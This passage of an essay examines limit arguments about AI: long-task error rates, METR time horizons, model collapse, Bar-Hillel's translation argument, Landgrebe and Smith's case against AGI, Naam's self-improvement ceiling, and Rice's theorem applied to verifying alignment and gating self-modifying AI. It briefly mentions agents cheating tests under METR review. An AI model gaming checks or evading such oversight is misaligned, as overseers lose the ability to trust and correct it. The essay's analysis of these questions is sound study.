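Errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies reduced this problem. Voting also requires each step to be small enough that the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one.

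The experiment refutes the claim that a model with a fixed error rate can't be used to complete a very long task without a mistake. It is only weak evidence about whether models can plan such a task, since people supplied the strategy and divided up the work. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program also solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. Many real projects don't divide into steps that each have one right answer for separate model calls to vote on.

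### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides evidence from more realistic work. It times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the model has a 50% chance of success.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's early data well. An agent's time horizon would then be like a half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 39 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks under two minutes.

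Ord has since abandoned this hypothesis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's newer view that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But Zhao proves that curves of this kind can't show whether the risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50% risk of failure each hour and the other half have a 1% risk. About 25% of attempts fail in the first hour. About 17% of the remaining attempts fail in the second hour, because most of them are at the easier tasks. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

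Tasks do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would succeed on all six runs of a task only once in 64 times. So repeated failure often means that the model lacks an ability the task needs, and voting won't supply it.

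Zhao also tested whether early steps are as hard in a long task as in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though these added only 144 tokens for one of the models. Here the constant-rate formula is too optimistic, because e rises with the length of the task. The effect may explain why Meyerson and colleagues' error rate stayed steady as they added disks, since each call dealt with only one move. *LEAD* (2026) likewise describes working from the current position alone as a way to keep errors from building up through the context.

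### How long a task AI can now complete

Time horizons have kept growing, whereas they would have levelled off if errors imposed a fixed ceiling. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They attributed the growth mainly to improvements in models' reliability and in their ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which LeCun's formula holds fixed.

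METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's 110 minutes, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. Under the constant-rate formula, the risk of failure per minute of human work would have fallen by a factor of about 22.

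The exact time horizons are uncertain. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the January version of the task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

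Success on METR's tasks may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, where instructions are vaguer and nobody has prepared an automatic test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters therefore have good reason not to read "a working week" literally. But the dispute is about the current horizon, and neither set of figures shows a task length that AI can't exceed.

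### How models forget

The other argument is about training data. Developers have already used much of the good text that people have written, and they increasingly add synthetic data, meaning material produced by models. In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues examined what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output, and they called the result model collapse.

Their simplest example uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which a mean and a variance (a measure of spread) describe completely.

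1. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve.
2. Calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new bell curve.
3. Draw 100 numbers from the new curve, throw away the old ones, and repeat.

Each sample's mean is slightly off, and later samples don't correct the error, so the mean wanders. The variance also goes up and down at random, but these changes multiply. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original, so the variance tends to shrink, by about 1% per generation with samples of this size. After 1,000 generations it is typically about 1/25,000 of its original value, and the curve produces nearly the same number every time.

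Rare cases disappear first. Something that happens once in 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will never produce it, and neither will its successors.

Shumailov and colleagues saw similar effects when they repeatedly retrained a small language model on its predecessor's text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original data. The researchers blamed the "indiscriminate" use of generated text, but many readers concluded that synthetic data was a dead end and that progress would stop when human text ran out. Nature's own news story was headlined "AI models fed AI-generated data quickly spew nonsense".

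How quickly models trained on earlier models' outputs lose variety depends on the size of the sample. Suppose each model exactly copies the frequencies in N outputs of the previous one. The chance that two random outputs differ then falls on average by a fraction 1/N each generation, so it takes about 69 generations to halve when N is 100 and about 693,000 when N is a million. This isn't a safe estimate for language models, because rare items vanish much sooner and real models add errors of their own. But it does show that forecasters can't tell from a proof of eventual collapse whether the next few generations will get worse.

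### Keeping the original data

The bell-curve example throws away the old data after each generation, which developers have no reason to do. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out what happens if each generation's output is added to the original data and all earlier output.

Take the task of estimating a mean, and suppose every generation adds a batch of the same size. The first batch is real, and the current model produces each later one. When the nth batch arrives, it makes up only 1/n of the pool, so its random error moves the estimate by only 1/n as much as it would alone. Independent errors add up by their squares. If one batch alone gives a squared error of 1, then after n generations the expected squared error is

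1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When each batch replaces the last, the squared error after n generations is n, so after 100 generations it is 100 rather than about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. In experiments with models that generated children's stories, molecules and pictures of faces, replacing the data caused collapse and accumulating it did not. However, the accumulated pool keeps growing, and so does the cost of training on all of it.

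*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) uses model collapse to argue that AGI and a runaway increase in machine intelligence are "not near" with current methods. Zenil assumes that a share α of each generation's training data is fresh data from the real world and that the current model generates the rest. An ideal learner converges on the truth if α stays constant. If α falls to zero, nothing corrects random drift, and Zenil proves that the model's mean wanders away from the true mean.

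The linking premise is that α must fall to zero in any system that improves itself. Zenil defends this as a requirement of autonomy, because such a system would eventually have to rely on its own output. But a shrinking share of real data isn't enough to cause collapse. In the growing pool, only 1% of the data is real after 100 generations, and the error is still bounded because the old data remain and each new batch counts for less. Zenil is more careful in a later version of the paper. He says his mathematical results apply to particular training loops and are "not universal claims about every neural system", and he accepts that a highly autonomous system could keep seeking evidence from outside.

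### What checking adds

Developers also rarely train on everything a model writes. They can have it attempt a problem many times and keep only the answers that pass a test. If the model solves a hard problem once in ten tries, 100 tries will almost certainly include a correct solution, and training on that solution makes the next success more likely. By identifying which answers are right, the test adds information the model didn't have.

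Reinforcement learning uses such tests as rewards. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Its network suggested moves, a search program looked ahead to find better ones, and the network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. All the training data were synthetic, but the rules of Go determined who had won, and AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any human player. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported a similar result for reasoning. Its model R1-Zero trained on problems with checkable answers, without examples of human reasoning, and its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

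In the early version of the paper, Zenil replies that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, had a perfect checker, and that none exists for language or the physical world. This is partly right, but an imperfect checker can still help. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers are then right, which makes them much better training data than the unfiltered answers. However, repeated training can teach the model to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. To catch such errors, METR, for example, has people review suspicious runs for signs that an agent has cheated the test.

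*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that self-improvement still tends to stall. When models criticise and revise their own text, the gains usually stop after a few rounds, and the models often miss their own mistakes. This is evidence against improvement by self-criticism alone, but weaker evidence about models that can run their code or submit their proofs to a checker.

### Information in principle and information in use

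A more general argument would apply even to a learner that made no sampling errors. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a process that works only on data from the world can't produce a result containing more information about the world than the data did. Zenil applies this to a model that trains on its own output, and concludes in the early version that "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible" in a closed loop.

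The inequality is correct, but its measure of information ignores how much computation is needed to extract that information. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product. The product determines the primes, because no other pair gives the same result, but nobody with an ordinary computer can find them. A program that eventually did so would add no information in the theorem's sense, yet it would let its owner use information that nobody could use before. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a player who works out good moves from the rules gains skill without gaining any new facts about the game.

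In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues formally defined the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. By this measure, processing data can increase the information in them, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Training a model on the results of long reasoning works this way. A model uses thousands of tokens to find an answer, and training on the result can let its successor find similar answers with less computation.

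The later version of Zenil's paper makes the same distinction. Two methods can obey the same information limit and still make very different predictions, because only one can find a useful explanation with the computing power it has. In Zenil's experiments with 48 small environments, each governed by a short program, letting the learner search a wider range of possible programs improved its predictions, even though it still saw the same 16 observations. In a separate test, a system that trained on its own conclusions became perfectly consistent with itself but no better at predicting the outside world. Observations that it checked independently led to steady improvement.

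That leaves little of the original timeline argument. Zenil now writes that a transformer would meet the requirement for sustained improvement if it learned to build working models of the world, test them with tools and revise them when they failed. Zenil may be right to doubt that present systems do this generally enough, but that is a judgement about current AI, and the theorems don't support it.

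METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined what happens when AI helps develop AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People also still direct the work, so it isn't a closed loop. Even so, the assessment is more relevant to a timeline than a theorem about models that learn only from their own text.

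Progress is slower where checking is difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can determine whether a research idea is worth pursuing, and finding out may take months, so developers have much less to train on than for code and mathematics.

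## Arguments whose decisive premise is not a theorem

Zenil's case about timelines turned out to depend on a judgement about present AI systems, not on the theorems. Other well-known impossibility arguments depend from the start on a premise about minds or about the world, though people present them as proofs and some include correct mathematics.

### The box in the pen

In June 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person working full-time on machine translation, according to Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*. By 1958 there were about 250. Two years later Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, called their goal a dream.

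The demonstration uses a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers immediately choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

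In 1949, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that more text helps only a reader who already knows about the world. A program that relies on neighbouring words will interpret "pen" the same way in "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", although only the first is about a writing pen.

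Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need "a universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. He allowed that a machine might do so too, but knew of no serious proposal for a machine that would make the same inferences as a person in the same circumstances.

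The argument depends on this premise, which isn't mathematical. The infinite number of facts is not an obstacle, since a program that can compare two numbers can derive all of those facts about chairs. The rest of the argument is that in 1960 nobody knew how to give a machine everyday knowledge. That supports Bar-Hillel's more careful conclusion, that such translation was out of the question "for the foreseeable future". It doesn't support the claim about imaginable programs, or his closing remark that a few per cent of the work would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

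Specialists took the argument seriously, and a US government study was still using Bar-Hillel's definition of the goal in 1971. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that a critical 1966 report by an American advisory committee ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless. Bar-Hillel made his argument before the report, but that doesn't show he caused either effect. He had recommended building systems that work with a human editor, which he thought practical.

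### How translation systems handle such sentences now

The argument was a good forecast for a long time. Sixty years later, *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested neural translation systems on 1,200 ambiguous sentences that require common sense. Each sentence came with a right and a wrong translation, and the systems preferred the right one only 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

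Language models then did much better without anyone writing an encyclopedia for them. A model trained to predict text learns much of what writers take for granted, including roughly which things fit inside others. Bar-Hillel had considered statistical methods and thought little of them. His survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), to which he attached the demonstration, has a section criticising their "overestimation".

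*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested whether models choose the right French pronoun when the choice depends on the previous sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 97% of the time when told to reason step by step, compared with 64% for an older translation system. But this mainly tests the use of context, because the model only has to find the noun the pronoun refers to and match its gender.

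The toy-box sentence is now too famous to test everyday knowledge well, so new sentences are more informative. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues asked contributors for material that at least eight of ten leading systems get wrong, and collected 3,456 examples in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026). One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, so a translator into Czech has to notice that holders of a men's record are men. All the leading systems used the feminine word. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acceptably translated about 42% of the examples in the part of the collection meant for comparing models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 32%.

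These scores show that Bar-Hillel's kind of sentence still causes errors, but they don't measure performance in ordinary use, because contributors kept only examples that most systems got wrong. The cause of the errors seems to have changed. When the researchers told the models what each translation had to get right, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some of these hints gave the answer away, but others only pointed to the difficulty, which suggests that models often have the knowledge they need and don't apply it without a prompt.

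Bar-Hillel's standard was the quality of a qualified human translator, who also makes mistakes. At WMT, an annual evaluation of translation systems, experts mark errors in both human and machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, report that in 2024 the best machine translation beat the human one in all three language pairs with expert ratings. The experts found errors in 19% to 42% of the human passages. So on the texts in that evaluation, fully automatic translation has met the standard that Bar-Hillel called a dream.

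### The claim that nobody can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have made a broader argument since 2019. In its first version, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they reasoned that AGI must be able to hold a conversation, that no mathematical model of human conversation is possible, and that AGI is therefore impossible. They described three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly: conversation fits no known type of mathematical model, it varies so much that nobody could ever collect enough data, and people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a learner can't recover it from their words.

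They extended the argument to intelligence in general in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated it in October 2026:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment. Such systems evolve, depend on context, exchange energy with their surroundings and have no fixed set of possible states.
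2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce its behaviour.
4. No machine will therefore ever achieve AGI.

They claim that nobody can obtain the models. They do not claim that the mind is non-physical, and they call their position a version of strict materialism.

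### What the gamble shows about learning

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at every possible case at one moment. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes over time,

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X] as T → ∞

Rolling a fair die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it thousands of times averages about 3.5, and so do thousands of people who roll it once each.

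Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

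Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000 and the median is 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few players with enormous winnings account for the high average.

The gamble shows that an average over many cases can be a very bad guide to what happens in one, but it doesn't show that a non-ergodic process is hard to learn. Somebody who watched a single player for 1,000 rounds would see the two multipliers come up about equally often, and could work out both the average and the typical result. They could even discover that a player who stakes only a quarter of his wealth each time typically gains about 0.6% per round.

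Landgrebe and Smith accept that one can't generalise from this example to real complex systems, because the gamble's rule never changes, whereas they think human affairs have no fixed rule. Their decisive premise is instead that, for anything human, the cases a system meets in use will always follow a different distribution from those in training. The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that the two distributions are the same, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that good results in training and testing guarantee nothing about the future.

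That is true of guarantees, but a system can do well without one, which the No Free Lunch theorems also allow. How well it does depends on how much stays the same when circumstances change. Grammar, arithmetic and the relative sizes of toy boxes and playpens are fairly stable, even though every conversation is new. People also learn from a limited past and act in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain responds adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But if the brain can do this, non-ergodicity is not what prevents another physical system from doing it. Their remaining claim, that people will never build or train such a system, is an opinion. They write that they "do not think" human mathematics could fully model complex systems, even with the help of machine learning, but they offer no proof.

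### Two theoretical objections and their replies

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorems, which show that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training may never find the right network, and that the theorems cover only a fixed function on a bounded region, while complex systems keep changing. Both points are sound, so the theorems don't show that AGI is achievable.

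Another objection starts from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith make three points in reply:

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.
- A simulation would need the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.
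- Even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict the open environment around it.

The point about measurement is a good reason not to expect AGI from a particle-by-particle copy of a brain, but no leading developer is trying to build it that way. Landgrebe and Smith also say that they "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". Their conclusion therefore differs from Turing's, because the halting problem stays unsolvable however much anyone knows. The point about the environment sets too high a standard, since no person can predict an open environment either. A simulation that behaved as intelligently as the person it copied would already be AGI by most definitions.

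### Whether AI needs a perfect model

William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the most detailed reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody now knows a method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert that no method could exist, but their evidence is mostly that known methods fail. To rule out new ones, they cite leading physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics was impossible. Rapaport points out that they offer the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility but give no comparable proof of their own.

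He also notes that they define complex systems almost as systems that nobody can model well enough to predict. Their second step is then true by definition, and the open question is whether intelligence has to be such a system. A complex-systems textbook they cite takes the opposite view and describes these systems as algorithmic.

Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. A machine can match a person's results without using the same process, and it only has to come within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Engineers also build things they can't fully analyse, including steam engines, which are one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples.

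*Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith's 2023 reply to another philosopher, compares AI to a weather forecast, which only partly reproduces the weather. The comparison works less well for mental tasks, because a program that produces a correct translation has translated the text, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain. Translation systems reached their present quality without anyone modelling a translator's brain.

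Rapaport did think the argument might show that statistical learning alone won't be enough for AGI. This is a more modest claim about one method, and experience with that method can test it. In 2023 he also doubted that programs like ChatGPT understood anything.

### Benchmarks and evidence that doesn't depend on them

Landgrebe and Smith respond to evidence of AI's progress by criticizing the tests behind it. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on a newer test with unpublished code when it was released, although Landgrebe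 and Smith acknowledge that its tasks were harder. They also cite evidence that companies privately tried many versions of a model on a popular ranking site and published only the best result.

These are real problems, but memorised solutions make scores too high, while faulty tests that reject correct programs make them too low. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say it would be a mistake to treat bad benchmarks as proof that AGI is impossible. They predict, however, that tests with continually renewed material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training data.

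Some results from 2026 count against this. The counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem was not in any training data, because nobody had found it before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics, unlike human affairs, follows strict rules. Conversation is a better test of their argument, because they chose it themselves in 2019 and a live judge can ask questions that no developer has prepared for.

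Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine simultaneously, then say which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the older GPT-4 for a person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish in which the researchers had predicted that the judges would beat chance. The judges were right in 47% of the 36 games, wrong in 44% and undecided in the rest.

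The Finnish judges may have had a small advantage that so few games could not reveal, and a short chat is much easier than the full range of human dialogue. Landgrebe and Smith also said in 2019 that passing Turing's original test would not be a useful sign of AGI. But they had called the obstacles to convincing conversation insurmountable, at a time when they could say nobody had come close. Their 2026 paper counts language models as partial models of a complex system. The success of language models shows that a partial model can do far more than the 2019 argument allowed, and no theorem establishes the limit of what such models can do.

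### When the definition of AGI decides the answer

In 2025 Max Schlereth announced a proof that AGI is impossible because of an "infinite choice barrier". He defines AGI as an algorithm that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. His theorem is that, in certain infinite sets of problems, every algorithm falls short of the best possible answer on at least one problem.

Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't apply to the definition's standard of human-level performance. It concerns nearly perfect answers to every problem in an infinite set, which no person can give. Schlereth writes that people can decide questions that no algorithm can compute, but adds that they "may still be wrong". A program can also give an answer that may be wrong. The theorem would rule out AGI only if AGI meant never falling short on any problem, and by that standard people don't have general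 intelligence either.

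## Limit results used to argue about AI risk

If AGI is impossible, as Landgrebe and Smith believe, nobody needs to worry about losing control of it. Other writers accept that AI may come to match people. Some of them use limit results to argue that an AI couldn't improve itself fast enough to become dangerous, and others to argue that nobody could ever be sure a powerful AI was safe. Both conclusions need linking premises, as claims about AI's abilities do.

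### The argument that self-improvement fizzles out

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people could design an even better machine, and that repeating this would cause an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added that each step might take less time than the one before. Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that this is almost certainly wrong because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size.

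Naam's example is computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N. Naam supposes, by analogy, that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. In the original post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. In Naam's updated version, the first successor is 40% more intelligent, the second gains another 19%, and the gains shrink until the AI has doubled its intelligence.

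A simple model reproduces both sets of figures. Give the original team an intelligence of 1, and suppose that designing a mind of level I takes I² units of work. Every generation of designers works for the same length of time, and designers of level I do aI units of work in that time, where a is a constant. They can therefore reach the level whose cost equals aI:

next level = √(aI)

At each step, the level I rises if it is below a and falls if it is above a, so it settles at a.

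With a = 1, an AI of level 2 designs a successor of level √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of its own level and matches Naam's figure. But a team of level 1 could then build only a mind of level 1, so it couldn't have built the AI. Building a mind of level 2 takes 4 units of work, so if a team of level 1 has just built one, a must be 4. The AI's successors then have levels of 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4. The first two gains are 41% and 19%, as in Naam's updated version.

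The model has a ceiling whenever the exponent is above 1. The table shows where the ceiling is if a team of level 1 can build level 2 in one generation.

| Work needed to design level I | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| I³ | 2.8 |
| I² | 4 |
| I^1.5 | 8 |
| I^1.1 | 2,048 |
| I | None |

The constant matters too. If the work required is I² and each generation does ten times as much work, the ceiling rises from 4 to 40. Nobody has measured the exponent or the constant, and no theorem gives them, because Naam's N² comes from simulating molecules. Hertling's reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of extraterrestrial civilisations from factors that nobody knows precisely.

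Even a ceiling of 4 isn't very reassuring, since an AI at that level would have four times the design ability of the whole team that built the first one. Gwern points out that neither Good's argument nor Vinge's requires intelligence to grow forever. An intelligence explosion would still matter if it stopped well above the human level.

### Resources, copies and small advantages

Gwern also objects that every generation in Naam's model has the same resources. Suppose instead that computing power doubles each generation, and that this doubles the work done. Then a is 4, 8 and 16 in successive generations, and the levels are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Intelligence doubles every generation even though the work needed to reach a level still grows as the square of that level. In practice, more computers take money and time to build, and twice as many may not do twice as much research. Naam acknowledged in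 a follow-up post that its graphs left out general improvements in hardware.

In the model, every generation also starts its design from scratch. If designers can keep the old design and do only the extra work needed for the new one, going from level 1 to level 2 takes 3 units of work, so a = 3. The next levels are about 3.2, 4.4 and 5.7, and they keep rising by up to 1.5 per generation, which is steady growth without a ceiling or an explosion.

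An AI can also copy itself, so its successor never has to be less intelligent than it is. Gwern notes that a world-champion Go player takes more than 15 years to train, while a company can copy a trained Go program onto another computer. Millions of human-level AIs could change society a great deal even if none of them designed a better one.

Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, published a related argument on its blog. The best chess programs improved almost linearly on the Elo rating scale for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially. If designing AI is like playing chess, exponentially growing effort will bring only steady progress. But every 400 Elo points multiply the odds in a player's favour by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit, and there is no agreed unit for intelligence.

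That steady progress also took chess programs far past the human champions. Gwern calculates that Komodo, a leading program in 2016, would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and had about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. A small advantage at each step can decide a long contest, which supports Aaronson's point that machines' methods can be imperfect and only need to be better than ours.

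Naam's better evidence is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and its own improving chips to design the next chips. Chip performance kept doubling at a roughly constant interval, with no sudden takeoff. This is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement must become almost instantaneous, but a constant doubling time is still exponential growth, so it isn't a reason to expect self-improvement to stall. Forecasters now also have more direct evidence about this feedback, such as METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic in October 2026.

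### Rice's theorem and the alignment of AI

An AI is aligned if it does what its designers intend. The claim that nobody could ever verify alignment usually rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program behaves that way. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, and these are easy to answer.

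The proof turns a perfect safety checker into a solution of the halting problem.

1. Suppose that a checker can tell whether any program is safe. A program that runs forever without doing anything counts as safe. Let B be a program that is unsafe.
2. Take any program M and any input. Write a new program that first runs M on that input in private, and then does whatever B does.
3. If M runs forever, the new program never gets to B, so it is safe. If M halts, the new program is unsafe.
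4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore shows whether M halts, which no program can determine for every M.

If doing nothing counts as unsafe, the same proof works with a safe program in place of B.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume there is a perfect judge function, which labels each output as acceptable or unacceptable for a given input. Even with this function, no program can tell for every AI whether all its outputs would be acceptable.

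In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that verifiably safe AGI is "not an engineering target deferred by current limitations". Other theorists have published undecidability results about containing or controlling AI. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list several and note that the one on controlling AI holds only "under degenerate conditions".

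Rice's theorem applies to accounting software as much as to AI, so it can't show that AI is especially dangerous. Like Turing's theorem, it doesn't rule out checking one system at a time, which is what a developer needs. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that people may be able to verify a fixed system at one moment, but argues that an AGI would keep rewriting itself and that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change.

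This is Rice's theorem again, applied to every possible change, but developers don't have to allow every change. They could put a fixed checker outside the AI's control and let it install only changes that come with a proof that the new version is still safe. The AI could keep changing, and every version would meet the requirement. However, the checker would reject some safe changes because they came without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita describes such methods as sacrifices, which is fair, but the theorem doesn't show how large the sacrifice has to be.

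### What a gatekeeper can and can't establish

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. If the rule is never to perform a certain forbidden action, the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens. But no method can confirm every safe program, because a program that has behaved well so far may still break the rule later.

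One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program performs the forbidden action if it finds one, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. A million-step test checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and found no counterexample, but proving the program safe would require proving the conjecture.

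Such programs are rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs from random instructions, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30%, while a 128-step test missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

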